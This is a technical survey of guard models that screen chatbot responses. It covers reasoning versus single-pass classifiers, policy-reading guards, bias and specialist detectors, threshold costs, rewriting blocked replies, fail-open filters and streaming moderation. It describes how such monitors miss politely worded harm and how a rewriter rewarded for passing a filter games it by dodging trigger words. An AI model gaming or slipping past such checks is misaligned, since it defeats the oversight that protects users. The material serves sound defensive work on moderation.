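Each z measures how similar the list is to one set of reference points, and σ converts the difference between the z values into a probability between 0 and 1. Na compared the guard, which generates no text, with GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons before giving a verdict. Na trained the guard on the same examples as GuardReasoner-VL, but left out the written reasoning.

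| | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 3 billion |
| F1 on all responses | 77.31 | 76.56 |
| F1 on text responses | 79.71 | 78.83 |
| F1 on requests | 75.91 | 78.71 |
| Tokens written per verdict | 0 | about 238 |
| Time per verdict | 68 milliseconds | 10.1 seconds |

ResponseGuard was about 150 times faster and slightly more accurate on responses. But it leads on text only when larger benchmarks get more weight. If the five text benchmarks count equally, both guards average 81.3. The result is stronger evidence that reasoning added little than that it hurt.

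Na also had GuardReasoner-VL write its reasoning again for the same inputs. The verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases, and longer reasoning was no more likely to lead to a correct answer. Na suggests that the response usually contains clear evidence of harm, so the guard has little to work out. Reasoning may be more useful for requests, where the user's intent can be ambiguous. Na acknowledges that the comparison of the two guards was not a controlled experiment, because they were built on different models and trained with different objectives.

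Na's explanation fits a response with bomb-making instructions better than it fits many biased responses. For example, advice to keep an eye on a flatmate's visitors looks harmless until the guard connects it with the user's earlier remark that the flatmate is Muslim. ResponseGuard reads the request, so it could learn that connection without writing anything down. But Na's benchmarks measure harmfulness in general, so the scores do not show how well either guard would handle such a case.

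Another practical weakness of reasoning guards is that their threshold is hard to adjust, because their scores tend to sit very close to 0 or 1. This is probably because the reasoning has already settled the verdict by the time they give it. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe responses, Iris Content Guard caught 93.2% of the harmful ones, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model, caught 48.3%. With a limit of 10%, they caught 97.5% and 87.0%. The comparison may favour Iris, since Ovalle and colleagues built both the guard and the benchmark.

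### Reading the policy at run time

Some guard models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, classify each response against a policy that the developer supplies with it. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

The input has to keep the policy separate from the text under review. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for these guards, gives gpt-oss-safeguard the policy in the developer's message and the conversation in the user's. It gives another guard, DynaGuard, a numbered list of rules and a transcript, and DynaGuard answers "pass" or "fail". *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard for the behaviour of AI agents. That guard treats the record under review as untrusted, presumably so that it doesn't mistake a sentence in the record for a new rule. It also names the rules broken, so a clinic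 using a guard like this could see whether a response broke its rule on side effects or its rule on stereotypes.

Classifiers still have difficulty following a new policy. The 4-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard was right 89.3% of the time on one benchmark but only 71.8% on another. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6% on a test with several policies at once. An answer counts only if the model applies every policy correctly, so even a guard that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score about 48%. A clinic with a long list of rules should still test them together as well as one by one.

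The guard's written reasoning can help a developer find an ambiguous rule, but it does not prove that the guard followed the policy. OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the supplied policy.

A guard can also read a policy without writing any reasoning. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter guard that answers a yes-or-no question about the policy and the text with a single token. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed 5% false positives, Shieldstral caught 65.7% of harmful responses, while the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 35.4% at its highest reasoning setting. For harmful requests, Shieldstral caught 40.4% and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 66.1%. This fits Na's view that reasoning is more useful for requests, though the two models differ in many other ways.

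Shieldstral's speed required a lot of training data, which Lenin and colleagues put at 54.1 million samples, including images. That is more than 90 times as many as the English version of HaloGuard 2.0 used. Developers who download Shieldstral do not have to collect this data themselves.

Other designs try to keep some of the benefits of reasoning with less delay. *LPG* (2026) argues that a guard needs to reason when it has to find the relevant clauses in a long policy, but reports that guards with written reasoning ran more than ten times slower. Its own guard reasons in internal states without writing the reasoning out. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) lets developers turn written reasoning on or off, and accepts either a custom policy or a list of categories.

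Developers do not always have to write the policy themselves. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) announced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. A professional body could publish a policy on bias in medical advice in the same way.

### A detector built for bias

In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) argue that ordinary classifiers learn surface patterns and miss what a biased sentence implies. General-purpose language models, on the other hand, often flag acceptable text when they lack clear criteria. BiasGuard therefore reasons through a written specification based on research in sociology and linguistics.

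BiasGuard first identifies any group in the text and the behaviour or trait linked to it. Then it compares the text with definitions of bias and identifies the type of sentence. A direct claim about a group is riskier than a report of someone else's claim, and a sentence that denies a stereotype is acceptable. Finally, it applies seven rules and gives a verdict with a confidence score from 0 to 100.

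The rules cover more than insults. One warns against using subjective words in place of facts, which could apply to calling a loss of kidney function "mild". Another covers the unintentional exclusion of a group, as in a definition of family that leaves out same-sex couples. But the first step in the procedure is to identify a group, and the kidney example doesn't mention one. The specification is also open to dispute. It gives "Africans are trafficking Africans in Libya" as an example of an acceptable factual statement, although some raters would call that a generalisation.

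Fan and colleagues trained BiasGuard in two stages, using labelled text from two datasets, ToxiGen and RedditBias. In the first stage, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote four chains of reasoning for each text, and the researchers checked its conclusions against the correct labels. A 14-billion-parameter model learned from the results. In the second stage, that model wrote eight chains for each text, and the researchers paired correct chains with incorrect ones for direct preference optimisation:

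loss = −log σ( β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)] )

Here w is a chain that reached the right verdict and l is one that reached the wrong verdict. π is the probability the model in training gives to a chain, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The loss falls as the correct chain becomes more likely and the incorrect one less likely, and β controls the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

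The table shows accuracy in per cent on the two training sources, using examples held back from training, and on three other datasets.

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with the rules | BiasGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 49.3 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| RedditBias | 57.5 | 53.9 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Implicit Toxicity | 34.6 | 54.3 | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 49.1 | 62.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
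| SBIC | 58.4 | 58.0 | 80.8 | 74.0 |

BiasGuard was the most accurate system tested on three of the five datasets. A classifier trained on ToxiGen beat it on that dataset with 90.3% accuracy but scored only 41.3% on Implicit Toxicity, so the classifier had probably learned patterns specific to ToxiGen. On SBIC, the model used to train BiasGuard reached 93.6% when given the rules.

The written rules seem to have mattered more than the special training. Averaged over the five datasets, the rules raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 59% to 74%, while BiasGuard reached about 76%. A developer whose guard model is good at applying a written policy might get most of the benefit by writing a careful standard for bias. BiasGuard's training is still useful because it brings this accuracy to a 14-billion-parameter model that a company could run itself. Fan and colleagues caution that nobody can verify BiasGuard's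 reasoning and that relying on it too heavily could leave some biases undetected.

### A guard for specialist fields

General guards can also miss harm that only a specialist would notice. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for finance, medicine and law. In one of its medical examples, a user asks how to give a nutrient solution as an enema, and the chatbot provides steps. The answer sounds professional, but the solution is meant to be injected into a vein, and giving it as an enema could cause infection or injury.

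Choi and colleagues collected technical terms from Wikipedia. They removed names of people and places, had GPT-4o discard terms unlikely to come up in harmful requests, and asked three people to vote on the rest. This left 2,646 terms, 1,012 of them medical. GPT-4o then wrote harmful requests based on the terms, with Wikipedia summaries for background. An older model, which complied readily, wrote the harmful answers, and a newer one wrote the refusals.

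Three language models from different companies labelled the results and wrote out their reasoning each time. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if at least two of the three chose the same category. The training set had 56,653 examples, including 19,907 from the three specialist fields.

On the specialist test set, ExpGuard scored an F1 of 92.7 on responses, ahead of 87.2 for the best rival, Aegis-Guard. On medical responses, ExpGuard scored 86.2 and the best rival, Llama Guard 3, scored 81.9. Perspective API, the classifier trained on online comments, scored 0.6 overall, evidently because a tool built to detect abuse is of little use against polite but dangerous advice.

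The specialist training data helped much more with requests than with responses. When Choi and colleagues removed it, F1 on requests fell from 93.3 to 85.3, but F1 on responses fell only from 92.7 to 92.0. A harmful answer may state plainly what a technical term obscures in the request, which would support Na's claim about where the evidence is found. The harmful answers also came mainly from one model, so they may have been easier to recognise than real ones.

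Keeling expected a medical chatbot to need professional labellers, and ExpGuard suggests a cheaper method. However, the only experts who checked its test labels worked in finance. They agreed closely with the three models, but that is little evidence about the medical labels, which come from the models alone. ExpGuard also checks for harmful advice rather than loaded wording. A clinic would have to change ExpGuard's category for unqualified professional advice, as it would with Llama Guard's.

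### Combining the designs

A developer can use a fast guard on every response and send only doubtful cases to a slower one. OpenAI does this for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content, and the slower guard, Safety Reasoner, then examines it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power.

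With the timings from Na's experiment, sending 5% of responses to the slower guard would add an average of about 0.6 seconds per response, compared with 10 seconds if it checked them all. But the slower guard only checks responses that the fast classifier flags. If the fast classifier has learned to recognise only abuse, it will let through a politely worded stereotype that the slower guard might have caught.

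The table compares the main designs. The data column describes the data used to fine-tune the guard itself, except where it lists what a developer must supply.

| Design | Cost per response | Changing the standard | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator scores itself (LaMDA) | A few extra tokens | New ratings, then retraining the generator | About 48,000 human-rated responses for safety |
| One-pass guard (HaloGuard 2.0) | One reading by a small model | New labels, then retraining the guard | 584,575 generated responses |
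| Reasoning guard (GuardReasoner-VL) | About 238 written tokens | New labels and reasoning, then retraining | 123,093 examples with reasoning |
| Policy-reading guard with reasoning (gpt-oss-safeguard) | Often hundreds of written tokens | Editing the policy | From the developer, a policy and some labelled test cases |
| Policy-reading guard without reasoning (Shieldstral) | One reading and one written token | Editing the policy | 54.1 million samples; from the developer, a policy and test cases |
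| Bias detector (BiasGuard) | Written reasoning for each text | Editing the rules, perhaps with retraining | Labelled biased and unbiased text, with reasoning from a larger model |
| Specialist guard (ExpGuard) | A short verdict from a 7-billion-parameter model | New examples, then retraining | 56,653 examples, about a third of them specialist |

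## Setting the threshold and handling responses that fail

To use a guard model's score, a developer has to set a threshold for blocking responses and decide what users will get in place of a blocked one.

### What each threshold costs

A service might write 100,000 responses a day, of which 2% are inappropriate. If its test catches 90% of the inappropriate responses and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it blocks 1,800 inappropriate responses and 2,940 acceptable ones. Acceptable responses then make up 62% of the 4,740 blocked. Of the 95,260 responses that reach users, 200 are inappropriate, or about 0.21%.

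The table compares this threshold with two others that the same invented test might allow.

| Threshold | Inappropriate responses caught | Acceptable responses flagged | Total blocked | Inappropriate share of delivered responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 75% | 1% | 2,480 | 0.51% |
| Middle | 90% | 3% | 4,740 | 0.21% |
| Strict | 95% | 8% | 9,740 | 0.11% |

Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one costs between six and seven acceptable responses for each extra inappropriate one caught. Moving from the middle to the strict one costs 49. Whether that is worth paying depends on how bad each error is. If a false positive has cost A and a false negative has cost B, the system should block a response when:

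P(inappropriate) > A / (A + B)

A clinic that considers letting through one inappropriate response as bad as wrongly blocking 19 appropriate ones should block any response with more than a 5% chance of being inappropriate.

The rule only works if the score is an accurate probability for the clinic's own traffic. A guard trained on equal numbers of appropriate and inappropriate responses will overestimate the risk in a service where only 2% are inappropriate. In that service, a response that scores 0.9 has about a 16% chance of being inappropriate, assuming that each kind of response resembles its training examples.

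The next table applies the middle threshold to services with different proportions of inappropriate responses.

| Inappropriate before the test | Total blocked | Acceptable share of blocked responses | Inappropriate share of delivered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,700 | 23% | 1.13% |
| 2% | 4,740 | 62% | 0.21% |
| 0.5% | 3,435 | 87% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 3,087 | 97% | 0.01% |

Real traffic can be close to the bottom row. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) replayed 150,454 requests from two days of a live service. With a filter on responses only, the system blocked about 172 turns, about 140 of which began with a harmless request. An automatic grader supplied the labels because privacy rules prevented people from reading the conversations.

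Hu and colleagues' main experiment used 1,250 English exchanges. Trained annotators wrote the requests, many of them deliberately harmful, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered. People then labelled the responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's content filter flagged 120 responses, of which only 16 were harmful, and missed 30 other harmful ones. It caught 35% of the harmful responses and flagged about 9% of the harmless ones, which is much worse than the invented test.

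Microsoft's filter has four severity levels, and developers choose the level at which blocking starts. Hu and colleagues blocked responses rated medium or high. Microsoft's definitions place stereotypes and prejudiced views in the low level, so this setting lets them through unless they also insult or demean a group. To stop them, a developer would have to block the low level too, which also includes text that praises or defends a group. Blocking from the low level up stopped 41% of the responses in the benchmark, compared with 9.6% at the medium setting. When Hu and colleagues blocked only the high level, the filter stopped 1.8% of responses, apparently without catching any of the seven that people had rated high.

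Hu and colleagues suggest setting a limit on how often users may see a harmful response, then choosing the most useful configuration that stays below it. When they tested only responses, 2.4% of turns had a harmful response and 85.7% had a useful one. Testing requests as well cut harmful responses to 0.96% of turns, but it also cut useful ones to 45.8%. Many of the blocked requests were harmful, but the generator would have declined them or handled them safely anyway.

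### Fixed messages and new drafts

The simplest way to handle a failed response is to replace it with a fixed message. Google's guidance for developers gives the example of a chatbot that apologises and says it is a language model and can't help. Such messages are easy to check in advance, but they can confuse people. When the guard in ServiceNow's workplace software blocks a summary, staff see "There was an error summarizing your incident" and cannot override the block. They will probably assume the software is broken. A refusal written for the specific request can explain the problem and suggest an alternative, but it also needs testing.

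The system can instead ask the generator for another draft. If each draft passes with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all K drafts fail is:

(1 − q)^K

If each draft independently has a probability q = 0.2 of being acceptable and the system generates K = 4 drafts per request, about 41% of requests (0.8⁴) get no acceptable draft. The system would need 14 drafts per request to get this failure rate below 5%.

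An average pass rate can hide these failures. Suppose drafts pass 99% of the time for nine requests in ten, but only 10% of the time for the tenth. The average is about 90%. If every request had that pass rate, four drafts would all fail for about one request in 10,000. Instead, all four fail for about 6.6% of requests, nearly all of them the difficult ones.

Redrawing also gives the test more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a request evokes a stereotype so strongly that 90% of drafts are inappropriate. At the middle threshold, 9% of all drafts are inappropriate but pass, and 9.7% are acceptable and pass, so nearly half of the drafts that pass are inappropriate. The user's chance of receiving an inappropriate response is 9% with one draft and 27% with up to four. It would be safer to treat two or three failures in a row as a sign that the request needs a different kind of response.

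LaMDA chooses among several candidate responses. Before fine-tuning, the model generated 16 and returned the one that scored highest on a combination of probability and length. The example below shows how the fine-tuned system's safety threshold and quality ranking work together. The scores are invented, the threshold is 0.8, and the ranking score is 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

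| Draft | Safety | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Ranking score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.20 | Passes, not sent |
| B | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4.25 | Sent |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.55 | Dropped |

Draft A is safer than draft B, but safety no longer counts once a draft has passed. Ranking drafts on the other qualities prevents the system from always choosing the dullest answer. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a bot that scores 70% for sensibleness by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". But if interesting drafts tend to be riskier, the ranking will favour drafts that only just passed. A clinic could reduce this risk by adding the safety score to the ranking formula.

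### Rewriting the failed response

Hu and colleagues also tried repairing flagged responses. A small classifier uses the request to determine whether the replacement should be a safe answer or a refusal with an explanation. A 4-billion-parameter model then writes the replacement, and the same filter checks it. If the replacement fails, the system blocks it and does not try again.

The researchers ran a second version with public tools on 5,654 requests from ToxicChat, a public dataset, with responses from GPT-5. People labelled the results in the main experiment, while language models graded the ToxicChat results. "Useful" means the user saw a harmless, relevant response.

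| | Main experiment, blocking | Main experiment, rewriting | ToxicChat, blocking | ToxicChat, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns blocked | 9.60% | 0.24% | 4.07% | 0.50% |
| Turns with a useful response | 85.68% | 95.04% | 92.55% | 95.99% |
| Harmful responses shown | 30 | 30 | 35 | 35 |

Rewriting recovered most of the blocked turns, and people judged all 117 replacements shown in the main experiment to be safe and relevant. Rewriting did not change the 30 harmful responses, because the filter had not flagged them.

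The gain in usefulness is less impressive than it looks because a refusal that addresses the request counts as useful. The classifier sent 83 of the 120 flagged responses to be rewritten as refusals. Only 16 of the 120 were harmful, so at least 67 of those 83 were harmless. In one case, a user claimed that Hindus are less successful because they are unintelligent. The original response explained why this was false and discussed education, discrimination and economic opportunity. The filter flagged this good rebuttal, and the system replaced it with a short message about a policy against harmful stereotypes.

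Rewriting can also remove useful details. In conversations touching on self-harm, some rewrites left out crisis information that the original had included. A response about fetish dating became advice on "alternative lifestyles" and "personal growth", although it kept the guidance on privacy and meeting safely. If a sexual health chatbot rewrote its answers this way, they would be safe but hard to understand.

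These problems may come partly from how Hu and colleagues optimised the rewriter's instructions. In the ToxicChat version, passing the filter made up 60% of the reward, relevance 30% and an independent measure of harmlessness only 10%, with extra penalties for clearly harmful or empty answers. The easiest way to pass a filter that reacts to certain words is to avoid those words, even if the result is vague. A stereotype expressed in polite language could also survive the rewrite.

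A rewriter may do better if it is given the rule that the response broke. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that scores a response against each policy separately. The rewriter receives the request, the failed response and the text of the highest-scoring policies. The test then checks the new version. If it still fails, the process repeats up to a set limit, after which the system refuses. For example, if a clinic's response broke the rule on describing side effects, the rewriter could receive that rule and replace "mild" with a figure.

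The policy scores seem accurate enough to be useful. On a scale where 1 means the relevant policies always rank first, the test averaged 0.86 across five benchmarks, compared with 0.59 for a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. But Bei and colleagues also used the test to choose the rewriter's training examples. If the test misses some kinds of inappropriate response, the rewriter may learn to produce them, and the final check will miss them too.

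Rewriting can be fast. In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues used small classifiers instead of language models to choose the type of replacement. This cut the average time for the choice and the rewrite from 13.8 seconds to 0.47 seconds, excluding the filter's own checks.

### Passing the response to a person

A person can judge context that the test missed, but reviewing every failure is expensive. The DICES raters typically took two minutes per response. At that speed, checking the 4,740 blocked responses in the first example would take 158 hours a day, or about 20 people working eight-hour shifts. Most users of a live chatbot also will not wait for a reviewer.

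Human review is better suited to slower work, such as drafting letters that staff will send. The Western Australian Government's *Reference Architecture*, a set of designs for digital services, includes a human approval step in its higher-assurance version. A medical chatbot could reserve human review for responses close to the threshold and offer anyone who may be in danger an immediate handover to a person.

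### GOV.UK Chat's decision

GOV.UK Chat is a UK government chatbot that answers questions using guidance published on GOV.UK. In 2024, testers trying to make it misbehave found several problems that its developers did not think they could fix by changing its instructions. The developers decided to add an output test, and the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) explains how they chose it.

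The team considered three designs. Calling a language model separately for each rule would be transparent and flexible, but slow and expensive. Putting every rule into one call would be faster and cheaper, but it would be harder to see why an answer had failed, and the long prompt might cause the model to make mistakes. A fine-tuned model could be more accurate, but it would require a large set of examples and retraining.

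The team chose to test outputs with one call to GPT-4o, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. The decision record reports good accuracy in testing but gives no figures. The team did only some preliminary work on fine-tuning, with GPT-3.5, and acknowledged that it would therefore have no evidence-based comparison. The case shows that a developer can test outputs without training a classifier, but not which method works better.

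The team also decided, at first, to tell users only that an answer had failed and not which rule it had broken, accepting that this would be less user-friendly than the rest of the service. They were particularly concerned about false positives, which would make the chatbot less useful, and considered false negatives acceptable in a closed pilot.

That last judgement became harder to defend as the service grew. A later four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app was open to up to 2,000 users. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, May 2026) then announced that the team was opening the chatbot to all app users. By then the developers were checking users' questions as well as the chatbot's answers, and using automatic monitoring to flag possible problems for human review. The chatbot can also give a partial answer when GOV.UK doesn't cover the whole question, which is often more helpful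 than a refusal.

According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026, the output test looks for material such as personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric. It returns the number of each rule an answer broke, so developers can see why the answer failed. The page does not mention stereotypes, but its list is incomplete and the team keeps the full rules private. The chatbot probably has fewer opportunities to express learned bias than a general-purpose one, because its instructions restrict it to published guidance.

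### When the test is unavailable

A separate guard can crash or take too long even when the generator is working. The system then has to either deliver responses untested (failing open) or withhold them (failing closed).

The 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a service that fails open, meaning that requests go through unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow. The service still returns the code for a successful request, along with an error message saying that the content was not filtered. An application that checks only the success code would deliver the unfiltered response without anyone noticing. By contrast, a guardrail system from GDP Labs marks content as unsafe when an error occurs.

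In the service with 100,000 responses a day, a one-hour failure of the test would affect about 4,170 responses if traffic were steady. Failing open would let through about 75 inappropriate responses that the test would have caught. Failing closed would withhold about 3,960 acceptable responses that it would have passed. A homework helper might reasonably fail open, but a therapy chatbot should probably fail closed, and it would then need to give patients another way to get help. The Western Australian designs require that the underlying work can continue without AI, which makes failing closed much less disruptive.

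A developer can sometimes avoid the choice by keeping a small backup classifier on its own computers. In LaMDA, the same model writes and scores the drafts, so the test is usually available whenever the generator is.

### Logs and appeals

Developers can start logging the test's verdicts before they let it block anything. Databricks offers a "Log" mode that runs a guard on live traffic and records its verdicts but delivers every response. People can then label a sample of the responses and calculate the error rates at different thresholds. However, users see every inappropriate response during the trial.

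Once the test is active, a useful log includes the original response, its score, the threshold, the rule the response broke and what the user received. If the system rewrites responses, the log should also include each attempt, as in the design described in *RAIL Guard* (2026). These records can be sensitive. GOV.UK Chat stores questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's October 2025 public record, *GOV.UK Chat*. It rejects questions that contain obvious personal data such as phone numbers, but a medical chatbot could not reasonably refuse to discuss a patient's health.

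Users often have no clear way to challenge a block. Under appeals, GOV.UK Chat's public record states only that the tool summarises guidance and makes no decisions. That is true of decisions about benefits or taxes, but the output test determines whether someone receives an answer. Microsoft allows authorised employees to review flagged text and correct its classification, but this is part of its monitoring for abuse rather than an appeal by the user.

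It is also hard for users to appeal a refusal if they don't know the rule behind it. The Government Digital Service keeps GOV.UK Chat's prompts private because its tests showed that publishing them would give attackers a significant advantage. Developers could name the rule's general category, such as personal data or medical advice, without revealing the prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a guard that can identify the words that raised its score, which could help a reviewer assess a disputed refusal. If the only such word was the name of a religion, the reviewer would have good reason to suspect a false positive.

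Appeals mostly reveal false positives, and only when users know that the system blocked something. Few users will notice and report a politely worded stereotype, so developers also need to check responses that passed. In the first example, a random sample of 1,000 delivered responses would contain only about two inappropriate ones. Reviewers would find more by concentrating on responses that scored just below the blocking threshold, but they would still need some random checks to find biased responses that the test had scored as perfectly safe.

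## Testing a response while it is being streamed

Chat services usually display a response as the model writes it, which is called streaming. A test of the whole response can't start until the model finishes writing, and by then the user may have read most of it. In voice chat, one of the uses listed in *PGuard* (2026), the user has already heard it.

Streaming also limits what a developer can do with a response that fails. LaMDA's system ranks complete drafts, so it cannot show one until it has ranked them all. A rewriter can change only the part that the user has not seen.

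### Four ways to time the test

A developer can hold back the whole response until it passes, release each sentence once it passes, score each token as it appears, or show the whole response and withdraw it if it fails.

Suppose the generator writes a 400-token response at 40 tokens a second, which takes 10 seconds, and the response turns harmful halfway through. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its guard took an average of 36 milliseconds to check the text so far, with about 10 new tokens between checks. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) reports that a token-level guard typically reacted seven tokens after the harm began. The table combines these figures and assumes that the test catches the harm.

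| Method | First text appears | Safe response complete | Harmful text the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything back | 10.04 seconds | 10.04 seconds | None |
| Release checked sentences | 0.29 seconds | 10.04 seconds | None, if the test flags the first harmful chunk |
| Score each token and display it at once | 0.03 seconds | 10 seconds | About 7 tokens |
| Display, then withdraw | 0.03 seconds | 10 seconds | All 200 tokens, the earliest for about 5 seconds |

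All four methods finish at almost the same time, so the main drawback of holding back the whole response is that the user sees a blank screen for ten seconds. Faster generators shorten this wait. At 320 tokens a second, the whole response takes 1.25 seconds, and few users would mind waiting that long.

Withdrawing text after it has been shown is the weakest protection, because the user may already have read or copied it. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) describes a guard that adds each new chunk to the earlier text and tests the result before releasing the chunk. In 101,653 test cases, the guard made the same decisions as a full rescan of the text after every chunk. But because it looks for fixed combinations of word patterns, it would miss a reworded stereotype, and Frost presents it only as a backstop.

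### Checking a sentence at a time

SentGuard, published in June 2026, holds new text in a buffer until the generator reaches a punctuation mark. The guard then judges the response so far, along with the user's request, while the generator writes the next chunk. The system displays a chunk only after it passes. The added delay is:

delay = (M − 1) × max(0, D − c) + D

M is the number of chunks, D is the time for one check and c is the time the generator takes to write a chunk. In the 400-token example, there are 40 chunks and each takes 250 milliseconds to write. Every check except the last finishes while the generator is still writing, so only the last check adds delay, which is 36 milliseconds. If the generator paused for each check, the total delay would be 1.44 seconds. At 320 tokens a second, the guard falls slightly behind the generator and adds about 0.22 seconds.

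These chunks are often shorter than a sentence, because the software also splits text at commas. It has no special rule for decimals, so it would split a dose of "2.5 mg" after the decimal point.

Yu and colleagues trained the guard on about 7,000 complete conversations and 49,000 partial ones. They cut off many of the unsafe responses close to the point where harm appeared, and labelled the text before that point safe and the text after it unsafe. On WildGuardTest, adding the partial conversations raised the share of unsafe responses caught within two chunks from 61.3% to 88.7%.

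Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two chunks across five benchmarks. It wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point, with rates from about 4.5% to 15.2% on individual benchmarks. They count chunks from the start of the response, not the start of the harm, so flagging an unsafe response counts as a success even if nothing harmful has appeared yet. On one benchmark, SentGuard flagged 96.4% of unsafe responses after a single chunk. SentGuard is instructed to judge only the response, but some verdicts that early probably depend on the request.

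### Finding the point where harm begins

A guard that scores every token needs training data showing where harm begins. But most datasets label only the response as a whole, as Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *ADTGuard*.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how to estimate where a response becomes harmful, in order to create training labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard from the Qwen team. The method cuts an unsafe response off after each token and has several language models continue it. If a second guard rates at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate. Because models sometimes write harmful continuations of harmless text, a language model then judges the text up to that token without guessing what comes next. The first token to pass both steps marks the start of the harm, and every later token gets the same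 label. In use, the guard stops a response after it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe.

Lenin and colleagues created HaloGuard 2.0's corrective training data by generating the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. They labelled every token before that point safe and every later token unsafe. Errors within 16 tokens of the change counted five times as much as others in the first stage of training and three times as much in the second. The finished guard stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The single-token rule lets it catch very short harmful answers.

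The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 had mostly learned to judge the request. When a response turned harmful partway through, it typically flagged the response 40 tokens before the harm began. Corrective training helped, but averaging the corrected model with the original undid some of the improvement. In an earlier round of this work, the corrected model alone had a recall of 72.6% on such responses, compared with 47.6% for the averaged model, but its F1 on the standard benchmarks was lower (76.3 compared with 81.0). A developer who chose by F1 would therefore pick the model that was worse at catching harm that begins mid-response.

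Even when a token-level guard catches an unsafe response, it lets some harmful text through first. When Zibakhsh and colleagues allowed false alarms on 5% of safe responses, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model caught 84.7% of unsafe responses, with a median delay of seven tokens. When they limited false alarms to 1%, it caught 61.0% and the median delay rose to 17 tokens. Lenin and colleagues advise holding back a short buffer when even a small leak would be unacceptable. A 20-token buffer would cover the median delay at either limit and postpone the text by half a second if the model generates 40 tokens a second.

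### Forecasting the rest of the response

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, April 2026) describes StreamGuard, a guard that estimates whether the rest of a response is likely to be harmful. In the paper's example, the opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing it would include some.

To create the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each for a partial response. A separate guard scored every completed version from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average became the target:

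risk = (1/M) × Σ score(partial response + continuation)

Here M is 16. If 12 completed versions score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number from the partial response, so it doesn't need to generate any continuations when deployed.

Kavumba and colleagues tested the guard on 813 unsafe responses. Its largest version caught 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size caught 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. On another benchmark, the two guards wrongly flagged 4.5% and 4.6% of safe responses.

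"On time" means before the end of the first harmful sentence, so a user could still see nearly all of that sentence. In 91% of the examples, the first harmful sentence was also the first sentence of the response, so the comparison provides little evidence about responses that turn harmful later.

The developer can make the forecast more or less cautious. Using the most harmful continuation as the target instead of the average raised on-time detection to 95.1%, but also raised false positives to 6.8%. Using the least harmful one cut false positives to 4.1% and on-time detection to 82.5%. Detection also depends on which models write the continuations. The guard's on-time detection was 93.8% when they all came from one Llama model and 85.9% when they all came from one Qwen model. The forecast reflects what those models tend to write, which may differ from what the deployed model writes.

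### Why early verdicts are unreliable

Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". It could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. A guard that stops the response immediately will block some legitimate chemistry lessons, but waiting may let the first steps of a dangerous recipe reach the user.

Methods for testing a streamed response differ in how long they wait before acting. Sentence buffering delays the text by a fraction of a second to give the test more context. A guard that looks for the start of harm can wait until the harm is explicit, but some of it may then reach the user. A forecasting guard can act sooner, but it may stop a response that would have been harmless.

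*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how missing context can lead a streaming guard to block harmless responses. The guard may block the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word, even if the response is about preventing overdoses. With GPT-4o as the generator, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model wrongly blocked an average of 28.4% of responses on four benchmarks of sensitive but harmless requests. A guard of the same size and family that read the complete response wrongly blocked 17.1%. An 8-billion-parameter streaming guard wrongly blocked 11.4%, so a larger model can make up for some of the missing context.

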